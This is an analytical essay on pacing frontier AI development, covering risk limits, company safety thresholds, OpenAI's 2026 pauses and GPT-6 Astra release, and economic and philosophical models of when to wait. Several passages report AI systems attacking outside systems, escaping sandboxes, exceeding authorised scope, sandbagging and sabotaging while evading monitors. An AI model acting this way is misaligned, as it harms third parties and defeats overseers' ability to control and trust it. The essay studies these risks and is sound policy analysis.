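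A monthly limit doesn't cap the total risk, however. The 18-month figure is for a takeoff at full speed, and pacing is meant to lengthen it. Three companies at the limit would run a total risk of about 60% over 30 months, as would five companies over 18 months. To keep the total at 40% in either case, the government would have to cut the monthly limit to about 0.57%. A better rule would set a risk budget for the whole takeoff and divide it among the companies and months, with more for the later, more dangerous stages.

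In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A 1% monthly risk of AI takeover is about one in 73,000 per hour, or some 14,000 times the aviation limit, and a takeover would be far worse than a plane crash. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's risk of death "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant per year. If a takeover killed everyone, a single AI company at the 1% monthly limit would expose each person to more than a thousand times that risk.

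The AI Futures Project calls its own 1% limit "enormously high". It chose that figure as roughly the best one country could achieve while a rival continued, not as a risk people would accept if they had a free choice. Any standard close to aviation's would mean stopping development today.

### Whether anyone can estimate the risk

Aviation engineers can't observe one-in-a-billion failures either. They measure how often individual parts fail, add backups and multiply the failure rates. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This method works poorly for AI because the backups may not be independent. A model that monitors another may share its blind spots, and in the Hugging Face incident, agents that were meant to work separately cooperated.

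The risk of a takeover can't be estimated from experience soon enough to inform the decision. Ruling out a 1% monthly risk per company with 95% confidence would take about 300 company-months without a takeover. With three companies, that would take more than eight years, and their models would have to stay the same throughout.

That leaves expert judgement. The AI Futures Project would take a weighted average of the assessors' estimates, but the result depends heavily on who the assessors are. If three equally weighted assessors estimate 0.1%, 0.5% and 5%, the average is about 1.9% and the company exceeds the limit, but without the most worried assessor the average is 0.3% and the company is well under the limit. The AI Futures Project also notes that METR's risk report, an existing outside assessment, contains no numerical estimates of risk.

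Rough risk estimates can still be useful for comparisons. If the same assessors judge that better monitoring would halve a company's risk, that is a reason to require the monitoring, even if their starting estimate was wrong by a factor of ten. But nobody can currently estimate the absolute risk well enough for a company's permission to depend on whether the figure is 0.9% or 1.1%.

### What would satisfy the Statement on Superintelligence

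The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a ban that would be lifted only with broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. It gives no numerical threshold for either condition and no procedure for meeting them.

A scientific consensus would need a defined group of scientists. Company researchers know the most about frontier models but have a stake in the answer, and independent researchers have much less access. An international panel, like the one on climate change, could plausibly review a detailed safety case that independent teams had tried and failed to break. Developers would have to disclose far more than they do now. Even then, the panel would have to predict the behaviour of a machine that nobody had built, whereas climate scientists study a system that already exists. If Irving is right that experts won't resolve their main disagreements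 before the outcome is known, the condition could not be met in time to help developers.

Public support is easier to measure, though someone would have to choose between a poll, a referendum and a vote in a legislature, and decide whether one country's approval is enough. The scientific finding has to come first, because people can't give informed support to a project whose danger is unknown. A reasonable test would be for the panel to publish its finding and then for elected legislatures to vote on whether to go ahead, after both sides have had enough time to campaign.

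Many supporters of the statement would accept a ban that lasted for decades. But anyone who wants developers to be able to earn permission has to specify who examines them and what counts as passing. Otherwise the statement leaves the most important decision to whoever is in power when a company first claims to have met the conditions.

### Conditional thresholds for automated research

The Institute for Progress would instead let companies continue to automate AI research unless they exceeded a threshold for unacceptable risk. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to develop guidelines that set such thresholds and specify how much human oversight automated research needs. The guidelines would also include "if-then" commitments that link each capability or risk level to a response.

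Crossing a threshold would lead officials to consider shifting compute and staff to other work, but it would not automatically stop a company. The institute doesn't think the present level of automation justifies this shift, but it wants a plan ready to use immediately after a very rapid jump in capability.

This arrangement could attract people who disagree about the future. Someone who doubts that AI will ever automate research expects the threshold never to apply, so they give up little by agreeing to it. The Statement on Superintelligence lacks this appeal to sceptics because its ban applies from the start.

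But the institute has not yet proposed the numbers, and companies hold most of the data needed to check them. METR and Anthropic have already disagreed about whether the company's July models had crossed its early-warning threshold. If officials needed months to settle such a disagreement, the company could train its next model in the meantime. A rule could prevent this by restricting the company until the disagreement was settled.

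### Promises with a clause about competitors

For now, the thresholds with the most effect are those companies set for themselves. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy linked specific abilities to specific safety measures, and the company promised to pause if it could not provide adequate ones. In February 2026, it rewrote the policy and dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

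OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its safety requirements in response to competitors, but only under certain conditions. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, publicly announce that it is relaxing the requirements, and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

A serious argument for such clauses is that if a careful company stops and a careless one continues, the world may face the same danger with less safety research. But the clauses weaken the promises to stop exactly when competition is closest. If the leading companies are a few weeks apart, none has a significant lead, so each can cite the others as its reason to continue. OpenAI's conditions, especially the duty to announce a change, reduce this problem somewhat, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

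### How GPT-6 Astra crossed a threshold and was released

OpenAI's framework had its hardest test in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and it paused any work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

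OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recent flaws, and Astra found and used two that nobody had known about. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first Critical model and that its safeguards were sufficient for release.

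OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that selected organisations got the model first and that paying users and outside software developers would follow within days. OpenAI limited the strongest hacking functions to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) says the company admitted this would also block some legitimate work on defending computer systems.

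OpenAI's grounds for releasing Astra amounted to an informal safety case. The company could no longer argue that Astra was unable to do serious harm, so it relied on the other two arguments, that safeguards would prevent such harm and that Astra would not attempt it.

The safeguards had clearly improved. In tests where people tried to trick the models into helping with forbidden cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try repeatedly, and if each attempt were independent, eight attempts would give them about an even chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. OpenAI also screens conversations with separate software, which would stop some of the attempts that Astra didn't refuse.

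OpenAI's evidence that Astra would not misbehave came partly from a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of the trials, and Astra did so in none. This is a large improvement, but even zero attempts in 100 trials would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

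The same company's *Safety overview* (2026) contains the strongest evidence against release. Astra is harder to monitor than Sol because it has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI points out that these results come mostly from tests in which it told the model to hide. The results weaken the argument that monitoring would catch Astra if it hid things on its own initiative, though they don't show that it does.

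OpenAI published this evidence voluntarily, though leaving it out would have been easier. The Michael Dukakis Institute praises the disclosure but objects that "'Critical' is OpenAI's threshold, on OpenAI's scale, assessed by OpenAI". There is also some doubt about who at OpenAI does the assessing. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic-risk team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists.

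The threshold delayed parts of Astra's development and led to stronger safeguards and narrower access. But it worked as a capability threshold. If Critical had been a red line, the finding of 1 September would have kept the model from the public.

### The pauses of 2026

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| July–August | Pauses some training for two weeks | Hugging Face incident and signs that Astra might be Critical |
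| 28 August | Restarts its largest training run | New safety and security rules in place |
| 20 September | Pauses training of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet |
| Late September | Shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| 1 October | Resumes training | Repairs and security tests complete |

The summer pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the changes that followed. The company now monitors all such training in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools, and staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. The monitoring takes about 20% as much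 compute as the work it covers. The company also wrote that it needed a broader approach than its current framework, which it used two weeks later to approve Astra's release.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, ending the September pause, and disclosed this on 23 October. For those three weeks, the public could reasonably have believed that the industry's most prominent pause was still in force.

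Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents got out of their closed environments and reached the internet through flaws that the company then repaired. OpenAI concluded that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is a much weaker claim than saying that no such route exists. METR and Redwood Research, which had found other weaknesses in a review earlier in the year, said they had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

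GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of test results keeping a finished product from the public. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision to withhold it on 28 September, three days before training resumed. A company that shelves a release can still train its next model, so the decision protected customers more than it slowed frontier development.

Anthropic also delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, but said the decision had nothing to do with any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI has stopped for days or weeks because of incidents and test results. In each case, the company that would benefit from continuing decided when the evidence was good enough to resume.

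### OpenAI's proposal for a shared threshold

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed shifting the burden of proof to developers across the industry. A company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards to progress past each of a series of capability thresholds. They also want limits on how far superintelligence can surpass people, though these could rise as safety methods improve. They want shared standards because OpenAI's September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it did not know whether other companies were being as careful.

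They would measure capability mainly by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. The measure is precise and hard to inflate by training for a particular test. OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki called for shared measures in an essay on 22 November (News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026)). But he acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning, which is where much recent progress has come from. InfoCom adds that outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's own code.

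At the first threshold, companies would have to show that they can still monitor their models. This requirement is sensible because most other evidence about a model's behaviour depends on monitoring. Astra might have had trouble passing this test, because OpenAI found it harder to monitor than its predecessor. Altman and Brockman write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. They leave open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

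## What waiting is worth

If a regulator waits for better evidence before letting a company train a stronger model, any benefits from that model also come later. Waiting makes sense only if the evidence is worth more than what people lose through the delay. In the 1970s, economists worked out how to compare the two for decisions such as whether to build on wilderness.

### The value of keeping a choice open

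Two papers from 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours irreversible projects too much. A country that floods a valley for a reservoir can't get the valley back, but if it waits a year, it can learn more and still flood it. Waiting therefore has an option value, even for someone who doesn't mind risk, and an analyst who only averages the possible results of building today leaves that value out.

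Suppose that going ahead with a stronger model is worth 100 if the model is safe and −300 if it isn't, and that there is a 20% chance it isn't. Going ahead now is worth 20 on average, so a society that had to decide today would go ahead. But suppose it can wait for a test that never fails a safe model, and go ahead only if the model passes. Waiting reduces the value of the later decision by 5%.

| Choice | Calculation | Value |
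|---|---|---|
| Go ahead now | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 | 20 |
| Wait for a perfect test | 0.95 × 80 | 76 |
| Wait for a test that catches half the dangers | 0.95 × (80 − 30) | 47.5 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 0.95 × (80 − 60) | 19 |

The test that catches half the dangers adds 28.5 to the value of waiting. Even a test that caught one danger in 50 would just justify the delay, because the possible loss is so large compared with what is lost by waiting. But false alarms lower a test's value. If the test that catches half the dangers also failed more than about 36% of safe models, going ahead at once would be better.

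The choice also has to survive the wait. Suppose there is a 30% chance that someone else goes ahead first without the test, which leaves the society with the untested gamble worth 19. Waiting is then worth

0.7 × 47.5 + 0.3 × 19 ≈ 39

That is still more than 20, but only because this society gets the full benefit of a safe model no matter who builds it. If it got half the benefit and all of the danger when someone else built the model, waiting would be worth about 28, and would stop being worthwhile once the chance that someone else went first exceeded about 41%. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if it brings information and the society can still make the choice afterward.

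A small trial can be better than either waiting or committing. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), the investor Gaurav Tewari applies this idea to companies deciding whether to adopt AI. In his model, a limited trial beats waiting exactly when what the company learns is worth more than the trial costs. OpenAI did something similar when it gave Astra's strongest hacking functions to only a few testers, but such a trial can't reduce the danger of training the model.

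### Why faster growth can justify slower adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman apply similar reasoning to technologies such as generative AI. In their model, every sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology might turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that switched cannot switch back. The damage grows with the technology's power. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster will come, but each year without one makes a disaster less likely.

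A sector should switch once

gain in output today > μ × λ × η × L

Here μ is the current probability that the technology leads to disaster, λ is how quickly a disaster would arrive if one is coming, η is the chance that the sector can't switch back, and L is the total future loss, in today's money, from being stuck with the harmful technology. Society should therefore adopt the technology gradually, starting where misuse would do the least damage. Adoption typically starts slowly and speeds up only once people are fairly sure no disaster is coming.

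Their most surprising result is that if the damage is large, a technology that improves faster should usually spread more slowly. Faster improvement makes L bigger. It also puts more of the benefits far in the future, so a short delay gives up relatively little.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a new technology is 50% more productive than the old one and has a 20% chance of leading to disaster. If a disaster is coming, it has about a 10% chance of arriving each year. Half of the sectors that had switched by then would be unable to switch back, with yearly damage worth twice their output. The old technology grows by 1% a year, and people discount the future by 5% a year. A sector should then wait about five and a half years before switching if the new technology grows by 3% a year, and about nine and a half if it grows by 4%.

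Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt the technology too quickly if they don't bear all of the damage it causes. Taxes set separately for each sector could correct this. If that is impractical, a government could ban the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a disaster looks unlikely.

These results support slow adoption more directly than a pause in training, because the model is about how widely people use a technology. They also depend on the simplifying assumption that people learn about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology.

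### When people learn only by using it

The economist Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this assumption "lab learning" and models the opposite case, in which society learns about AI's harms only by using it. In his model, if AI is harmful, the chance that anyone notices in the first of two periods equals the share of the economy that uses it, so a society that waits to adopt AI learns nothing about whether it is harmful.

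His set-up gives clear answers with the numbers from the first example, if 100 and −300 are now the results of full use in each period. If society can reverse its decision, it should use AI everywhere at once, because it gains 20 on average in the first period, learns whether AI is dangerous, and can expect another 76 in the second. It should do so even if the chance of danger is 30%. Society then expects to lose 20 in the first period, but what it learns makes the second worth 66.5.

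If use is irreversible, society should start by using AI in about two thirds of the economy and decide about the rest later. But if a laboratory test would catch half the dangers without anyone using AI, society should wait for the result before using AI at all. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so the recommendations differ only because of how people learn about the dangers.

Gans writes mainly about familiar harms, such as lost jobs, misinformation and weaker computer security. His argument is much weaker for a loss of control over AI, because people might have no second period in which to use what they had learned.

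The Hugging Face incident fits neither assumption well. OpenAI would have learned little about its agents just by waiting, but it could have learned much the same lesson as it did from the incident by running them in better isolation, without an attack on another company. That is a reason to invest in safer tests, which would let people learn by doing at a much smaller scale than the whole economy.

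### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) allows for both ways of learning. In their model, a company decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. The company knows at least as much as the regulator but is keener to go ahead, because it bears less of the harm or receives more of the gains. The regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or how much keener it is. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), adds that regulators often can't know in advance whether learning is possible.

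The two economists prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best possible result in the worst case. The limit caps how far the company may scale up in each period, and the regulator adjusts the cap as its own evidence changes. For example, the regulator might let a capability index rise by three points a quarter, allow a larger rise after a year without serious incidents, and allow no rise while it investigates an incident. The regulator should set each cap at the level where it would stop if it controlled the technology itself.

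The proof depends on what a company reveals when it stays below the limit. If a company that is keener than society to proceed stays below it, the company has probably seen bad news or has good reason to wait for more information, and society gains from its caution too. If the company has seen only good news, it goes up to the limit, and society does as well as it would have under the regulator's plan.

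They also prove that, when the number of possible levels is finite, this is the only policy that offers the same guarantee and that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. That matters for a pause because companies can ignore a threat to stop them if they expect the government to back down.

The theorems don't determine where the limit should be. They also assume that the regulator can measure how far the technology has advanced and enforce the limit, and that no rival is beyond the regulator's reach. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call for a pause looks premature in hindsight, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, a few weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack is the kind of evidence that should make a regulator lower the limit, though it doesn't prove them wrong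 about 2023.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

In all three models, society survives its mistakes. The economist Charles Jones, in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), asks how long people should run an AI that makes them richer every year but also has a constant yearly chance of killing everyone. In simplified form, they should continue as long as

g > δ × v

where g is the growth that AI adds each year, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and another purchase adds less to their lives.

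Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year, the yearly risk of extinction is 1%, and a year of life is initially worth six years of consumption. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, people should run the AI for 40 years. By then they would be about 55 times as rich and would have accepted a 33% chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses value somewhat faster (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2 instead of 1), they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%.

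These two societies have the same AI and estimate of the danger. They differ only in how much they value being very rich, and no test of a model could resolve that difference.

Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk if AI helps them live longer. Extra money matters less to people as they get richer, but a longer life is the same kind of good that extinction would take away. The philosopher Nick Bostrom bases his whole case on this comparison between life gained and life lost.

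### Bostrom's surgery comparison

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues for accepting a large risk of human extinction. This surprised many readers, because his earlier work helped make extinction a subject of academic research. He compares developing AI to risky surgery for a heart condition that will otherwise kill the patient fairly soon, while some critics compare it to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and he hopes that superintelligence could cure most of what kills them, including ageing.

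He first compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it, counting only the interests of people alive now. Without superintelligence, they have about 40 years left on average, roughly the difference between global life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. The average person would then live for about another 1,400 years (1 / 0.0007).

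If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%.

The limit is high because the possible gain is large. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would fall to 33%. The 1,400-year figure depends on a complete cure for ageing that works quickly and reaches everyone, and nobody has shown that any of this is possible. But Bostrom's argument doesn't require the full figure. If success raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 100, the limit would still be 60%, far above the risk that most supporters of a pause would accept.

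### How long the patient should wait

A patient can also postpone an operation until surgeons get better at it. In Bostrom's next model, safety research reduces the risk by a constant percentage each year, while people continue to die of other causes. The best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[ p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

where p is the risk today, r is the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, which he sets at 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, people should not wait at all. The formula gives these delays:

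| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9 years | 4 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 5 years | 1.9 years |

If safety research is very fast, people don't have to wait long, and if it is very slow, they usually gain too little from waiting. Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate pace. Even then, the best time to launch comes before it is safe by ordinary standards. If the risk falls by 10% a year, people should launch when it reaches about 19%, because after that another year of waiting would lead to more deaths than it prevented.

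However, the model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year, because that constant rate produces a life expectancy of 40 years. But 62 million of the world's a little over eight billion people die each year, or about 0.75%, since most people are far from old age. With that death rate, the best delay for a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year is about 20 years instead of nine. The true answer lies between the two, because today's population would age during the wait.

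Bostrom refines the model in several ways. If people care less about the distant future, they should wait longer, because most of the extra 1,400 years counts for less. They should wait less if life after a successful launch would be much better as well as longer. He also takes into account that most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying now. When he assumes a moderate aversion to such gambles, based on health economics, the simple model's 97% limit falls only to about 93%.

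The answer also differs from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. In his view, a society that gives extra weight to its worst-off members should therefore wait less. But if ordinary medicine were about to reduce deaths from ageing by 90%, most people could reasonably wait 50 years for a much safer launch.

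### Moving fast and pausing late

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after the most powerful systems are ready. Until then, researchers have to study weaker ones. Once a system is ready, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research, so he expects rapid progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for perhaps another year, and slower progress after that, when the easier problems have been solved.

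If he is right, a month's pause at that stage would achieve more than a month's delay today. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, people should pause for some months or a few years once the system is ready, and in several they should also speed up development beforehand.

Bostrom also adds safety tests to the model. The starting risk could be any of seven equally likely values from 1% to 99%, averaging 50%. Researchers run a new test each time they have cut the remaining risk by a fifth, and the system's chance of failing each test equals its risk. A single test does little to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, because the system would pass 90% of the time in the first case and 80% in the second. But repeated failures reveal that a system is very dangerous. People should therefore launch sooner after a series of passes and later after failures,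 rather than choose a date in advance. This ability to adjust the date is the option value in the first example. He notes that the tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

The advice to pause late is the weakest part of the argument. Companies move fast by default. To pause at the critical moment, a company would need a secure system, either a large enough lead or an agreement with its rivals, and managers willing to temporarily give up the largest profits in history. Bostrom himself says the leading developer is only a few months ahead. If society can't be sure of pausing later, an early pause could still be better, even if it achieves less per month.

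His plan also requires people to build the dangerous system before they make it safe. He compares launch dates as if nothing could go wrong before launch, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test.

### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. Rules written in a hurry could burden useful products without reducing the danger. An exemption for national security could move the work into military programmes, where fewer outsiders would see it. Enforcement could require surveillance powers that a government would later misuse. He also fears that a short pause might become permanent.

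He prefers that the leading company use part of its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new authority and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium or an international ban could last longer but would bring more of the dangers on his list. He still sees a place for a limited agreement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

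Anyone who designs a pause should plan for these dangers. But Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of them is, so his list can't show that a pause would be worse than continuing. Several also depend on how the pause is designed. For example, a ban without a military exemption wouldn't push the work into secret programmes.

### Future generations, consent and other wishes

Critics object most strongly that the calculation counts only people alive today. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls this very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work emphasised the enormous number of people who might live in the future. In 2003 Bostrom showed that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction and future people counted as much as present ones.

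Bostrom says that he leaves future generations out, and has told critics that he doesn't think this view is correct overall. He considers it one part of a more complete moral view, and thinks it useful to work out what follows from each part separately. He adds that governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, which fairly describes most public spending. But a voter who would pay little to make distant generations richer may still care a great deal whether those generations exist.

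Bostrom writes that his analysis implies no particular policy. Häggström doesn't accept this disclaimer. He says it lets Bostrom deny responsibility for a reckless conclusion that readers will take as advice, and he fears policymakers will use the paper. Despite the disclaimer, Bostrom writes that surgery is the appropriate comparison, and he ends with a slogan about how fast to go. Someone who reads only the abstract could easily miss how much the conclusion depends on whose interests count.

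Häggström also argues that most people's wishes go well beyond their own well-being. He expects that most would find it absurd to be asked whether they would accept even a 1% chance of AI killing everyone in 2030 in exchange for a thousand years of life. In the model, a person who cared only about lifespan and would accept at most a 20% risk would have to value 1,400 years of life just 25% more than 40. Some people may do so, but many more probably care about their children, their culture or the survival of humanity.

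Bostrom discusses one such wish, people's concern for their families. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but adult children may want an earlier one for their parents' sake, and he expects the two to roughly cancel out. That is reasonable for lifespan, but it doesn't cover the wish that humanity continue after everyone now alive has died, which only extinction would defeat.

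The surgery comparison is also weak on consent. A surgeon operates on one patient who has agreed to the risk, whereas a company that launched superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone, including people who had refused it. Häggström admits that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. He would instead require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. A majority could still impose a deadly risk on the minority, as the old and ill might on the young, but majority consent is a much stronger justification than the decision of a few companies.

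Bostrom's simple model can favour a launch that almost everyone would call mass murder. In a footnote, he writes that the risk could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The model would then favour a launch that was certain to kill 96% of people, as long as the survivors lived for 1,400 years, because average life expectancy would rise.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

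Some of these disputes are about facts. Researchers could find out more about whether dangers appear in tests or only in wide use, how fast safety research reduces risk, and whether ordinary medicine can slow ageing without superintelligence. Better evidence would not settle the disputes about values, including how much future people count, how much risk is acceptable in return for a longer life, and who has to agree.

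But the facts determine how much the values matter. The table starts from a 50% risk and compares Bostrom's aim, the life expectancy of people now alive, with the aim of giving humanity the best chance of long-term survival. It assumes that all other threats of extinction add up to 0.1% a year, an invented figure, and that superintelligence would end them.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Best delay for people now alive | Best delay for humanity's survival |
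|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 170 years |
| 10% | 9 years | 38 years |
| 50% | 4 years | 8 years |

If safety research is slow, people with these two aims want opposite things, so no pause could satisfy both. If it is fast, both want to wait at least four years, which is longer than any pause a government has seriously considered. Nobody has measured how fast safety research is, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) treats its speed as the central unknown in any plan to pace development.

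## Ways to buy time, and how much safety the time buys

A government can slow frontier AI development by limiting how companies use their chips, which models they use for research, or how much risk they take. These limits delay development by different amounts, and the delay makes people safer only if researchers use it to make AI systems less dangerous.

### Four rules for American companies

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed four rules that the US government could impose on its own. The government would start with a pause, the simplest rule, and move to rules that work better but are harder to run. Two of the rules, compute minimums and a research lag, are alternatives, so the government would choose one.

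| Rule | What it restricts | How auditors check it | How a company could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All work that makes frontier models stronger, including unreleased ones | Confirm that all active compute serves outside customers | Generate training data early and save it for later |
| Compute minimums | At least 70% of compute goes to customers and 25% to published safety research | Inspect compute use from inside the company | Have a customer produce training data |
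| Research lag | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research | Review how staff use each model | Describe capability research as testing or safety work |
| Risk limit | Each company's estimated monthly risk of an AI takeover | Make independent estimates with an employee's level of access | Pressure the assessors to find its models safe |

A pause is easy to check because any chip that isn't serving customers has to be idle, so nobody has to judge what a piece of research is for. People could still find more efficient ways to run existing models during the pause, so the same chips would do more when training resumed.

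The compute minimums let companies keep most of their income, but a dishonest company could use a customer as a front. The customer would run the model on thousands of tasks, keep the best answers, and sell them back to the company as training data. To prevent this, the group would ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on records of how customers use their models.

The minimum for safety research is harder to enforce, because much research improves both safety and capability. The group proposes making companies publish the code and results, so that a company that used this compute to make its models stronger would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors. But a company won't test safety methods on its secret production designs, which most need testing, if it has to reveal those designs. The group suggests starting with a minimum of 5%, letting auditors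 approve some redactions, and raising the minimum only if the research proves useful.

With a nine-month lag, the public would probably use a model before its developer could use it to build the next one, whereas developers usually go first. The lag would also delay when a model could secretly shape its successor. As with conditional thresholds, people who doubt that AI will speed up AI research would give up little by accepting the lag. But auditors would have to decide which uses count as AI research. An exemption for safety work would give companies a reason to label other research as safety work, while a rule without one would keep safety researchers from using the best models.

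Of the four rules, only the risk limit (1% a month in the group's example) rewards a company for becoming safer without slowing down.

### Amodei's extra year or two

In his September essay, Amodei supports slowing down, which he thought made little sense in 2023 because he couldn't see what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 weren't capable of much deception or hacking, so using them to study alignment (making a model pursue the goals its developers intend) was like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Current models do deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can now study how this happens.

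He believes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if companies used the time for alignment. He doesn't say by how much. To gain that time, he proposes that companies give outside evaluators the same level of access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

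*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for a law, which NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) describes. Companies would assess the risks of training and internal use as well as of released models. Government bodies or licensed organisations would test models for national security dangers. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies. After training a new frontier model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make later models more capable, with narrow exceptions for safety and alignment tests. Finally, authorities could stop the training or use of extremely capable models that failed safety standards.

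The waiting period is the speed limit on self-improvement. It works like the AI Futures Project's research lag but is at most a third as long. The last principle also covers training, unlike the law Amodei proposed in June.

Anthropic has voluntarily begun a 14-day version of such a wait, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. The company also delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks, from November to January, to protect its weights from theft and improve its alignment work. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that Amodei considers this delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

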